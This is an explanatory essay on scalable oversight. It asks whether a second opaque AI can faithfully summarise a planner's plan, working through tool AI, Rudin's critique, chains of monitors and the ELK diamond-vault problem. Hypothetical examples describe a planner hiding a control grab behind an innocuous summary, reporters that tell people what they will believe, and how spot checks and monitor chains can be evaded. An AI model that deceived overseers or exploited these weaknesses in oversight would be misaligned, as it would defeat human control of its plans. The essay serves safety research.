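# Can one opaque AI model be trusted to summarise another's plans?

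## What it means for one opaque model to summarise another's plan

An AI system can draw up a plan that no person has time to check. One proposed remedy is to have a second AI system explain the plan to the people who must approve it. Suppose a city's engineers ask an AI model to plan a redesign of the power grid, and it returns 10,000 steps. These include ordering transformers, closing roads, setting the relays that cut the current when a line fails, and choosing the night when a district moves to new equipment. Reading the whole plan carefully would take the engineers months, so a second model reads it and writes them a four-page summary.

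The model that wrote the programme is the planner. The model that wrote the four pages is the summariser, and the engineers, who have to say yes or no, are the overseer. (In many experiments a weaker AI model stands in for the human overseer.)

Something close to this already happens inside AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects remarks from staff about reading that code. One OpenAI researcher barely looks at raw code any more, and another sees no real choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first wrote. Bodkin and colleagues think approval without comprehension is meaningless, and they want auditors to question staff, who would have to answer without AI help. Relying on a summariser,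 by contrast, assumes that second-hand comprehension can be good enough.

### Two black boxes

The engineers need a summariser partly because they can't look inside the planner and see why it chose each step. The developers of a neural network know how each unit works and how training set the strength of the connections, but they mostly cannot tell why a given input leads to a given output. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) give the usual definition: a system is opaque, or a black box, when people can see what goes in and what comes out but not why one produces the other.

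A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from proprietary ones. Her main example of a proprietary function is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested after release. Disclosure would remove that kind of opacity, but it would do little for the grid. The city could require disclosure in its contract, receive every number in the planner, and still have no idea why step 4,000 comes before step 4,001. The summariser is opaque in the same way, so the engineers now have two systems they cannot understand.

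Opacity alone is no reason to reject a model's output. Doboszewski and Elder look at how astronomers reconstruct pictures of black holes from sparse radio data, and argue that opaque methods can be trusted there if other methods independently check the results. Whether the engineers can trust those four pages therefore depends largely on which checks on them don't rely on an opaque model.

### Error, omission and deception

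The simplest way for a summary to fail is by containing an error. The four-page summary gives the outage at a northern substation as two days, while the plan gives it as two weeks. The remedy is a second reading by a person or model that does not make the same mistakes, but that independence is hard to achieve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when an AI checker shares the failure modes of the AI it checks, the amount of work that looks verified can hold steady while the amount that is sound falls. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, find a similar problem among tools for explaining neural networks, where several methods may agree and all be wrong. If three copies of one summariser agree on "two days", their agreement is therefore little more evidence than one copy's answer.

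Now suppose every sentence in the summary is true, but it leaves out step 7,204, which disconnects a hospital's backup supply for a night. However many independent readers check the summary against the plan, sentence by sentence, they will find nothing wrong. The engineers can't simply forbid omissions, because a summariser that reduces 10,000 steps to four pages has to leave out nearly everything. Omitting step 7,204 is a failure only because knowing about it would have changed the engineers' decision, and the summariser has to predict which facts would do that. The remedy therefore has to start from the engineers' concerns. Before they see the summary, they can list the facts that would make them reject the plan and demand an answer on each, with step numbers. This covers only the dangers they thought of, so they also need someone who has a reason to look for others.

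Deception is worse, because the fault is where the overseer is least likely to look. Suppose the planner acquired its own objective in training, and a few hundred scattered steps in its plan route control of the relays through one remote account that it can use. The summary describes this as "consolidated maintenance access". A deceiver can use errors or omissions, and often doesn't need to say anything false. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments in which a judge questioned a single adviser, and many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

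A good track record helps guard against honest error, but much less against a model whose objective is to win approval, since that model can be accurate on everything except the one point that matters for its objective. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a model's check as evidence only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper limit, whatever strategy the other model uses. In practice, this means using checks that neither model can predict or steer. A second opinion from a copy of the planner would be nearly useless, because the copy may well share the planner's objective.

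### Faithful and plausible explanations

An engineer can check the summariser's statements about the plan's contents by reading the plan. Other statements give the planner's reasons, for example that it rebuilds the eastern substation first because demand is growing fastest there. The engineer can't confirm from the plan that this was the planner's reason.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction that most later work uses between faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible ones, which convince people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example, a separate component that learns from examples to write explanations, closely resembles the summariser. Such a component learns what a good reason sounds like. The summariser could therefore cite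 growing demand, as an engineer would, whether or not demand played any part in the planner's choice.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation shown to be faithful if it helps people make better decisions. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would decide better with the tool because the silly-looking explanations would make them distrust the wrong answers, yet the highlighting would be unrelated to how the model works. The engineers might be happy with a summariser like that while the coincidence lasted, but they could not tell when it had ended.

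A summary can also be faithful without showing that the plan will work. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a faithful explanation describes the model and leaves open how the world works. The planner may really have put the eastern substation first because of growing demand, but its forecast may still be wrong, or the new transformer may burn out in the first heatwave. The planner's true reasons matter a great deal to an overseer who suspects a hidden objective, but one who mainly worries about blackouts needs evidence about the grid.

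### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin thinks it is a mistake to use a second model to explain an opaque one. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, she argues, it "would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation model that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no good reason to trust any of its explanations. Users also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

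Rudin's alternative is to use models simple enough to read. Part of her evidence comes from her work predicting failures in New York City's power grid. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and the team could interpret the results, which let them correct the data and do significantly better. But that was a prediction problem whose features people had chosen and could name. It is hard to see what the readable equivalent of a 10,000-step planner would be, and the engineers would presumably use one if they had it.

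The reply to Rudin is that explanations are false in places but can still be useful. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares them to idealised models in science. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. They do, but the law still gives the pressure well enough over a wide range of conditions. Fleisher's main example from AI is LIME, a tool that makes small changes to an input, records the black box's responses, and fits a simple formula to them. Applied to a model that told wolves from huskies, LIME showed that the model was relying on the snow in the background. The formula was nothing like the network's own calculation, but it correctly identified the role of the snow, which was enough to show that the model would fail on other pictures.

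On this view, an explanation has to be faithful about the question someone is deciding, but can be loose elsewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly propose grading faithfulness by task, or even by single decision, instead of labelling an explanation faithful or unfaithful. If the engineers want to know whether any step leaves a hospital without power, a summary that gets the cable budget wrong may still be good enough.

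This reply defeats the claim that no simplified explanation can ever help, but it doesn't resolve Rudin's original worry, because the engineers still need some way to know that the summary is sound on hospitals in particular. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which takes the same side as Fleisher, requires the user to stay aware of where and how the explanation departs from the truth. Physicists can do this for the gas law because they can measure gases. But explanations of neural networks usually have no ground truth to measure against, as Schuster and Boge note, and Fleisher concedes that different tools often disagree about what drove the same decision.

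### What a spot check can catch

The engineers might skip explanations and read a sample of the plan. Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 steps is harmful and they read 100 steps chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes the harmful step is 1 in 100. They would have to read 5,000 steps for an even chance of including it, and 9,900 for a 99% chance. These figures assume they recognise the harm when they see it. If they would miss it half the time, reading 100 steps gives them a 1 in 200 chance of catching it.

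Sampling is far better at catching common faults than a single sabotaged step. If 5% of the steps were bad, the same sample of 100 steps would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues rely on this in their audits, which look for a general loss of understanding among staff. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure.

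Random checks are useful because a deceptive model cannot dodge them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that has to meet some number J of requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against the records, a schedule that breaks any requirement fails with probability at least 1/J, however cleverly the model argues. Each passed check adds to the evidence that the schedule is sound. With 10,000 requirements, though, reducing the risk of accepting a schedule that breaks one of them to 1% takes about 46,000 random draws, many of them repeats, so it would be quicker to check every requirement once.

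The harm may also come from a combination of steps. For example, one step might take a hospital's main supply offline and another its backup, which is dangerous only because both happen on the same date. A random sample of 100 steps would include both about once in 10,000 tries, and an engineer who read them 60 steps apart might not connect them.

### The hope that checking is easier than producing

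Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues give two definitions: making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). The grid plan raises both difficulties. So does an example in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), which involves training a model to work out from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge AI. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

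Most of them rest on the hope that "evaluation is easier than generation", as the alignment researcher Jan Leike put it in his 2022 post *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. For example, filling in a sudoku can take an hour, while checking a finished grid for repeated digits takes about a minute. Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case, since a machine does all of the checking.

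Checking work is not always easier than doing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. He also notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on AI in university mathematics, argues that the difference depends on whether an easy check exists. Without one, judging the work takes roughly the competence needed to do it, and often more, because a plausible mistake is harder to catch than to avoid. Much of the grid plan, like the diet, looks hard to check.

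In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives an example that suggests a way to narrow the gap. An AI has written a whole code base with subtle bugs that people are bad at finding. If a second model points to a possible bug, a person can decide whether it is real far more easily than they could have found it. Similarly, if a summariser flags step 7,204, an engineer can open the plan, look up the hospital, and know within minutes whether the warning is right. But if the summariser reports no dangerous steps, the engineer has no specific step to check. Approving the plan depends on that report being true, and a long run of confirmed warnings does not establish that it is.

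Researchers have tried many ways around this, beginning with a 2012 proposal for an AI that plans and explains but does not act. The attempts differ in what the second model sees, how much a person can check without trusting that model, and how they can fail. The test for each is whether it would give an overseer who cannot read the whole plan or see inside either model good grounds to approve or reject the plan.

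## The 2012 proposal for an AI that plans and explains but does not act

GiveWell evaluates charities for donors, some of whom kept asking about the Singularity Institute, a small group worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), who then helped to run GiveWell, explained why it would not recommend the institute. The institute hoped to work out a safe goal for an AGI before anyone built one. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from giving an AGI such a goal above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for it, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called tool AI.

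### Tools and agents

His example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one on a map. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick the driver.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by what each does after calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent carries out A. A tool summarises the calculation in a user-friendly way, including what A is, what A would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would score well on P. The same program therefore makes the plan and summarises it, and people decide what to do next.

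He did expect mistakes, since a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong action first. But a program that only follows those two instructions isn't trying to bring anything about, so he saw "no reason to expect its step (2) to be deceptive". His tool also differed in this way from an "oracle", a question-answering AI that has goals of its own and is kept in a box. He also expected a tool to give its users "transparent views" of its reasoning, which they could use to try out a goal before giving it to any agent.

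The proposal works only if programmers can separate the calculation from the next step, and then replace an agent's instruction to execute the result with an instruction to explain it. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all the software of the time. IBM's Watson, which answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each.

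### Plans nobody can read

Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, begins with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, while the user of a tool would see both and pick the second. Armstrong grants that the tool would be useful even if it listed only variations on killing and lobotomising people, because the programmers would learn that they had specified the goal, P, badly and could fix it and run the program again.

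That assumes they can tell which plans are the horrible ones. An efficient plan for killing everyone would be a list of actions, such as funding one laboratory, running some algorithm and emailing a particular politician, or perhaps just a sequence of commands to type. Nothing in it would state the outcome. Nobody could judge such a list by reading it, so the choice between plans would depend on the summaries. Armstrong therefore calls writing good summaries "nearly the entirety of the problem".

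The program needs a standard for judging summaries, such as whether people in the future would agree that a summary was good. Depending on how the programmers define agreement, a plan to kill everyone could top the list under the description "cure all humans". So could a plan to take over the world and rewire people's minds until they agreed. Any standard based on the reader's reaction has this weakness, because a plan can meet the standard by changing the reader.

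The programmers could instead try to define a good summary by what it has to cover rather than by reactions to it, but they would have to get that specification right. Armstrong gives human autonomy and the company of genuine equals as things they might forget to include. A summary could then leave out that a plan sacrifices one of these and still not count as bad. The institute had wanted to write down what people value so that an agent could pursue it. Armstrong argues that Karnofsky's design, which seemed to avoid that task, still requires it in step two, where the standard for a good summary plays the same role as the agent's goal.

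This seems right about omission, because a summariser can't tell which steps to report without some idea of what people value. Armstrong also says that a badly designed standard is as bad as an agent, but that claim depends on a further assumption about what the program is maximising.

Commenters under his post argued about this. Suppose someone asks for a sturdy bridge. One program ranks designs by how sturdy the bridge would be if someone built it, so a persuasive description doesn't raise a design's rank. Another ranks its possible outputs by how likely each one is to result in a sturdy bridge once people have read it. Persuasive outputs rank higher in this second program, because people won't build a design that fails to persuade them. Karnofsky's definition describes the first program, but most of Armstrong's alarming examples require the second.

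Armstrong gives a partial answer using the example of a plan that tells people to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on. People would stop after the first two, so a program that predicts this would give the plan a low score. Plans score well if people won't want to stop them, at least until it is too late. Step one therefore rewards persuasiveness, because a plan's success depends on people continuing to carry it out. The programmers could tell the program to assume that people will carry out every step. That would remove the reward for persuasion, but many of the resulting plans would fail as soon as somebody objected.

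Armstrong says people can't simply look at several summaries and choose the best, because they don't know what is being summarised. Engineers given two four-page accounts of the grid plan can tell which is clearer, and if the accounts conflict they know where to start looking in the plan, but to judge which is more accurate they would have to do the reading that the summary was supposed to save them. Programmers could train the summariser on toy plans that people do understand, but success there would not guarantee accuracy on a plan that changes humanity's whole future. Armstrong accepts that spot checks would help a little, and concludes that a tool is slightly safer than an agent.

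### The line of code that says "report"

In an earlier exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, Karnofsky had sketched tool AI as a few lines of code. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of each possible action, and selects the action with the highest score. The last line is a single command to report that action. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered on the institute's behalf that this last line involves a problem about as hard as the others.

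His first example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Suppose it recommends a pawn move and reports that every other move loses. The true answer to "why?" is a search tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, each ending in a position scored by a formula. This explanation is perfectly faithful, but no human player can use it. A shorter answer would include only a few branches. A player could still test the claim by proposing another move and asking how it loses, since one losing line is easy to follow. But to check the whole claim, the player would have to try every other move and every way of playing on from each.

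In Yudkowsky's second example, the AI gives a DNA sequence and says that the protein it codes for will cure cancer. People couldn't confirm by their own reasoning that the chain of amino acids would even fold into the promised shape. But the example is less damaging than it looks, because people could test the claim without understanding the AI's reasons. A laboratory can make the protein and look at its shape, and doctors can run a trial. Deep Blue's advice can also be tested, by counting its wins. A summary matters most where a trial would come too late, as with a plan to rebuild a city's grid or Armstrong's plans for the whole species.

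Yudkowsky expects the obvious fix, making understandability part of the goal, to cause new problems. Suppose the program chooses its words so that the reader ends up with accurate beliefs. He adapts a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is no way, death is certain and near, and this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will despair on reading this and commit suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the report true.

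If the program instead chooses its words to bring about good outcomes, it may tell the user something false to get them to do what it scores as good. If it is rewarded for the user's happiness, it has an incentive to talk the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky objected that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but becomes alarming when someone tries to write down what the program should maximise. He didn't say that any one of these failures was certain.

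### Reporting by a fixed rule

Karnofsky could reply that his report step was never meant to maximise anything. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, he made the idea more exact using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent. AIXI predicts what it will observe by combining a huge range of possible programs. Nobody could run it in full, but its equations are precise enough to argue about. Karnofsky's version would calculate the best policy, and a fixed algorithm with no goal of its own would "print" it in readable form. A second fixed algorithm would use AIXI's own probabilities to answer questions of the form "what will be its effect on ___?" The program would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would question and adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. After many rounds of this, they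 might begin to automate.

A fixed printer deals with the patient's case because it does not search for the words with the best effect, so it won't choose a report for leading to a suicide. But Yudkowsky doubted that it would have anything readable to print. The programs inside AIXI could represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or in some form nobody has thought of, and the people running it would not know which. AIXI's plans are bare output signals, with no concepts attached that a printer could put into English.

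He also thought that questions about effects contain a hidden value judgement. Every action has too many consequences to list, so a useful answer gives the ones people care about. Suppose there are two ways to get his grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. A program that assigns no value to music might not mention the difference. It might also offer to free up a great deal of computer storage without mentioning that this would overwrite everyone's music.

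This objection assumes less than any other objection to tool AI. It requires only that the summariser have incomplete information about what matters to its readers, not that it have a hidden goal or superhuman intelligence. Karnofsky's second algorithm, which answers questions, helps only someone who thinks to ask about the music.

Karnofsky answered that software developers deal with problems like these all the time. He couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, yet its route map shows him what the program predicts and roughly why. Yudkowsky brought up the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be very hard to say why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good interfaces for seeing why. Neither man gave evidence about what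 the winners could see.

The route map is a good summary because drivers already understand roads, the whole route fits in one picture, and anyone who doubts it can check the street signs. Most plans lack these advantages. But even the route map doesn't show how the app affects traffic, and nobody had to program the app to hide this. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay on gwern.net, points out that many drivers follow such directions at once, which changes the traffic. People in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse these apps of making it worse.

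### Does every summary need another summary?

A route can be summarised by its distance and driving time, but a commenter on Karnofsky's post asked how the program would summarise a more general plan. It could show the score it gives each option, but that wouldn't help someone who worries that the scores are wrong. It could describe the consequences in words, but that would take a great deal of intelligence, particularly if the plan led to a world very unlike this one. The part of the program that wrote the description would also not be a safe tool by Karnofsky's definition, because it would give one summary without showing the others it might have written or explaining how it arrived at this one. Providing that information would take another summariser, which would have the same problem.

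The argument needs four premises. The first is that people can't read the planner's calculation directly. The second is that putting it into readable form takes intelligence, and the third is that anything intelligent enough to do this is itself too opaque to read. The fourth is that people can trust an opaque system's output only if they have an account of how the system produced it. If all four hold, the series of summaries never ends, and no summary in it gives anyone grounds for trust.

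The argument does not apply to Google Maps because the second premise is false there. Drawing a line on a map takes very little intelligence, and programmers can read the code that does it. The premise seems true for the grid plan, since someone or something has to decide which 50 of the 10,000 steps the engineers should hear about.

The fourth premise is the weak one. An engineer can confirm a warning about step 7,204 by reading that step, however the summariser came to write the warning. A trial of the cancer protein ends the series in the same way. The regress therefore shows only that further explanations alone cannot make an explanation trustworthy. It does not undermine claims that a person can check directly, but a report that the plan contains no dangerous steps cannot be checked that way.

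### A chain of monitors

A commenter under Armstrong's post proposed another way to stop the regress, aimed at its third premise. People would watch a modest AI that they could understand. That AI would watch a somewhat stronger one, and so on up to the planner. No single step would have to span the full gap in ability between a person and a superhuman machine.

This works logically if people can read the first monitor, because the series then has an end. It may still be unreliable, because every monitor has to judge a system more capable than itself, and mistakes accumulate along the chain. If each of ten links independently has a 95% chance of passing on the one fact that would change the decision, that fact reaches the overseer only about 60% of the time. For a 99% chance overall, each link would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. These figures are invented and cover only honest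 mistakes. A scheming planner would need to get past only one link, and would presumably look for the weakest.

The commenter also assumed that a lesser AI would be more transparent. Others under the same post discussed how much of the software of 2012 was transparent. One gave the example of a simple spam filter, which adds up the evidence from each word in an email. People can learn little from its thousands of separate numbers, but they know why the method works and what to adjust when it fails. Another replied that, apart from a handful of very simple methods, everything in use was more opaque than that filter. A spam filter could perhaps flag suspicious words in a grid plan, but it could not follow a more capable AI's reasons for the order of the substations.

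The assumption fails more plainly with neural networks. A small language model is weaker than a large one, but its developers mostly can't say why it gives a particular answer either. A chain of ever smaller networks therefore ends in a network that is still opaque, and people need a way to test its reports that doesn't depend on understanding how it works. A weak monitor may have other advantages, such as being less capable of elaborate deception, but those are separate from transparency and need their own evidence.

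### What each side assumed about transparency

The commenter who proposed the chain also noticed that the two sides were talking about different kinds of AI. Karnofsky had in mind a program with separable, human-written parts, which developers would improve by running it, looking at the results and adjusting it. Armstrong stipulated a superintelligence and assumed its plans would be unreadable. Yudkowsky thought most AI algorithms were unintelligible unless somebody worked hard to make them understandable. He wanted parts of his own future AI to stay understandable to its programmers, and expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty and possibly the point where his plans would fail. He thought it possible, but hard, to build a superhuman planner whose thoughts could be translated for people without any reasoning about what people understand.

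Karnofsky's post makes an important concession, that some routes to AGI might rule out a tool mode. His example was a "black box" copy of a human mind. He added that such routes would mostly rule out the institute's approach too, which was a fair point against the institute but didn't help his own proposal. Developers have since taken a route of roughly that kind. They can still prevent a neural network from acting and let it only write text, so half of the tool design survives. But they can't add a fixed program that prints out the network's internal calculation, because they don't know how to read that calculation. Instead, the network learns to write its reports in the same training that teaches it everything else.

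Today's models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and easily describe plans in ordinary words, so Yudkowsky's image of a planner with only bare output signals is also a poor guide to them. But a fluent description may not match the plan or the reasons for it.

Even a working tool might not keep people in charge for long. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that users check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and Karnofsky's own last step, automating after enough good results, would make this deliberate. Human review also slows decisions. If it takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast, and a competitor that drops the review gains an advantage. The essay predicted that users would come to prefer agents for such reasons, and companies now sell AI models that act on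 their own.

The engineers could still use a summariser, but they couldn't trust its summary on the grounds that a simple, readable program produced it. If nobody can write the reporting step by hand, somebody has to train it and decide what to reward when no one can tell a true report from one that is merely convincing.

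## The diamond vault: training a model to report what another model knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train the reporting step that Karnofsky had expected programmers to write. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tries to align future AI systems with human interests. They used "latent knowledge" to mean what a model has worked out about the world but doesn't show in its output. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to state this knowledge ELK, after the paper's title.

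A solution would let the grid engineers rely on a report that no step is dangerous, even though they can't check that claim themselves. If they knew that the summariser always passed on what the planner had worked out, the report would be as good as the planner's own forecasts.

### The vault

In the thought experiment, a diamond sits in a building full of sensors, locks and other machinery. No person knows how to work all the machinery together, so an AI does it. The AI's main part is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch and rate some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search program then tests many series of actions in the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

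Anyone can see whether there is a diamond in the video, even though nobody can follow the actions. The search selects actions only by how well the video scores. Keeping thieves out produces a good video, but so does swapping the diamond for a glass copy or feeding the camera a recording. The search can therefore select actions that deceive people even if no part of the system aims to deceive them.

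More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on them, partly because a capable enough system might fool any set of cameras. They also didn't want to keep buying sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

They would rather question the predictor. Suppose it correctly predicts that the footage will still show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera. It could hardly do this unless something in its calculation tracked the tampering. They have no formal definition of what a model "knows", but in their central kind of case, some feature of the calculation tracks a real event, and the prediction is accurate because it does.

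To access that feature, they add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in plain language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the answer is no, people reject the plan without needing to understand how the theft would work. The engineers could likewise ask whether any hospital will lose its backup supply, though they would still have to think of the question.

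People can't supply correct answers for the cases that matter most, so they train the reporter on easier ones. In these, a weak AI runs the vault and tries only simple things, and any tampering is obvious. People watch and write down whether the diamond is there, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI takes over the vault.

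### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce a direct translator, which puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. The table shows how each would answer when asked where the diamond is.

| Stage | What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
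|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody comes | The diamond | In the room | In the room |
| Training | A thief carries the diamond out | An empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| Training | A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A photograph with visible edges | Gone | Gone |
| Later | A thief feeds the camera a flawless recording and takes the diamond | The diamond | Gone | In the room |
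| Later | The AI swaps the diamond for a perfect copy | What looks like the diamond | Gone | In the room |

To make the difference exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of linked facts in which learning one fact changes the probability of others. The person's network has an entry for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network may instead have an entry for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator finds the diamond among these entries and converts its position into one of the person's values. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then reasons from them as the person would.

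Training compares a reporter's answers with human labels, and the translator and the simulator give the same answers on every case that people judge correctly. When people make mistakes, the simulator scores better. If people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, a perfect translator matches 990 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. Real labels can be much less accurate. For *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which language models do far better than people. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. A reporter trained on them would score best by learning how people guess.

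*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the "human simulator" as just one example of a reporter that reasons for itself when it should be reading the predictor. The name may suggest a model that wants to please, but such a reporter may do badly on harder questions whether or not it seeks approval, because it has been trained only on questions that people can answer.

### Harder training cases

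The obvious fix is to include cases that fool people in the training. One person could operate the vault and try to deceive others who are watching, and the operator's account would serve as the correct answer. Say the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the watchers think of flaws 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them, and conclude that all is well. Training now penalises a reporter that imitates the watchers.

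But training could then produce a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well as the translator on everything a human operator can devise. It still fails when the AI uses something no person knows about, such as an unfamiliar effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

AI assistants might first teach people about transistors. Christiano and colleagues argue that this could fall short even if the assistants are honest. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments, may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than any process that has to leave people understanding it. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might be far more expensive to train. Since they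 want a method that adds only a little to the cost of the original AI, people could fall behind the predictor even with excellent teachers.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

If the two reporters can't be told apart by their answers, perhaps training can favour one for how it works. Developers often have training minimise a sum:

total = error on the questions + weight × penalty

When two reporters make equally few errors, training should settle on the one with the smaller penalty. So the task is to find a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

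Penalising complexity may not favour the translator, because with a large enough predictor the simulator is the simpler of the two. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, but that model stays the same size as the predictor grows. The translator only has to locate each fact in the predictor, but the rules for doing so may get longer. If the predictor represents a room as rigid objects, counting the people in it is easy. If it uses molecules, atoms or physical fields, the rules for finding a person get longer each time.

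A penalty on computing time has a better chance, because the simulator must work through a person's reasoning from the beginning, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already calculated. But the penalty would favour the translator only if the training cases required hard reasoning that the simulator couldn't avoid, and Christiano and colleagues doubted that they would. An encrypted message, for example, is so hard to decode that neither reporter could do it, so including it would give neither an advantage. They left open whether someone could design better cases.

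Another proposal penalises the reporter for reading later stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor works out that the thief takes the diamond before it works out whether a torn screen will later reveal the theft on camera. A translator can stop at the theft, while a simulator has to read on to the torn screen. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if no one can ever find out. At the moment of tampering, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that people won't believe one happened. To avoid the penalty, a reporter could stop there and answer that the diamond is safe.

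Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across cases. If two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. But a bad reporter could learn to give false answers that pass whatever checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some false but consistent set of answers would always exist, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. It is less clear whether finding such a set would take more computing than answering honestly, and they called their argument far from watertight.

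ARC then invited the public to do better. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, including one to Karnofsky. One proposal favoured reporters whose answers change gradually. Suppose thieves put a false picture in front of the camera a little faster each time, until one does it between two frames. Between the last two attempts, the translator's answer barely changes but the simulator's flips from "gone" to "in the room", so this rule would favour the translator. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its description of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" hardly changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so the translator's answers would change abruptly too.

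Another idea was to reward varied answers, since the simulator gives the same answer for a safe diamond and a perfectly hidden theft. But a bad reporter could use the predictor's activations to choose randomly among explanations that fit the video. ARC found a counterexample to every family of proposals it described, though some of the counterexamples needed extra assumptions about how the predictor worked.

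### Possible failures and likely ones

Christiano and colleagues treat the research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a predictor, and a bad reporter that the training might produce from it. The builder can reply that this scenario contradicts itself, or that training would find the good reporter after all, but not merely that such a predictor is unlikely. The proposal fails if the builder can't rebut the scenario.

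They chose such a strict rule because a method may work on AI of roughly human ability and fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. The rule also made their work faster, since they could try many ideas on paper in the time one experiment would take. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

The objection is that these counterexamples show only what training could produce. The predictor has to represent the diamond anyway, so looking up that representation may be the most natural way to answer a question about it. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible themselves and noted that people who are optimistic about AI safety often expect something like it.

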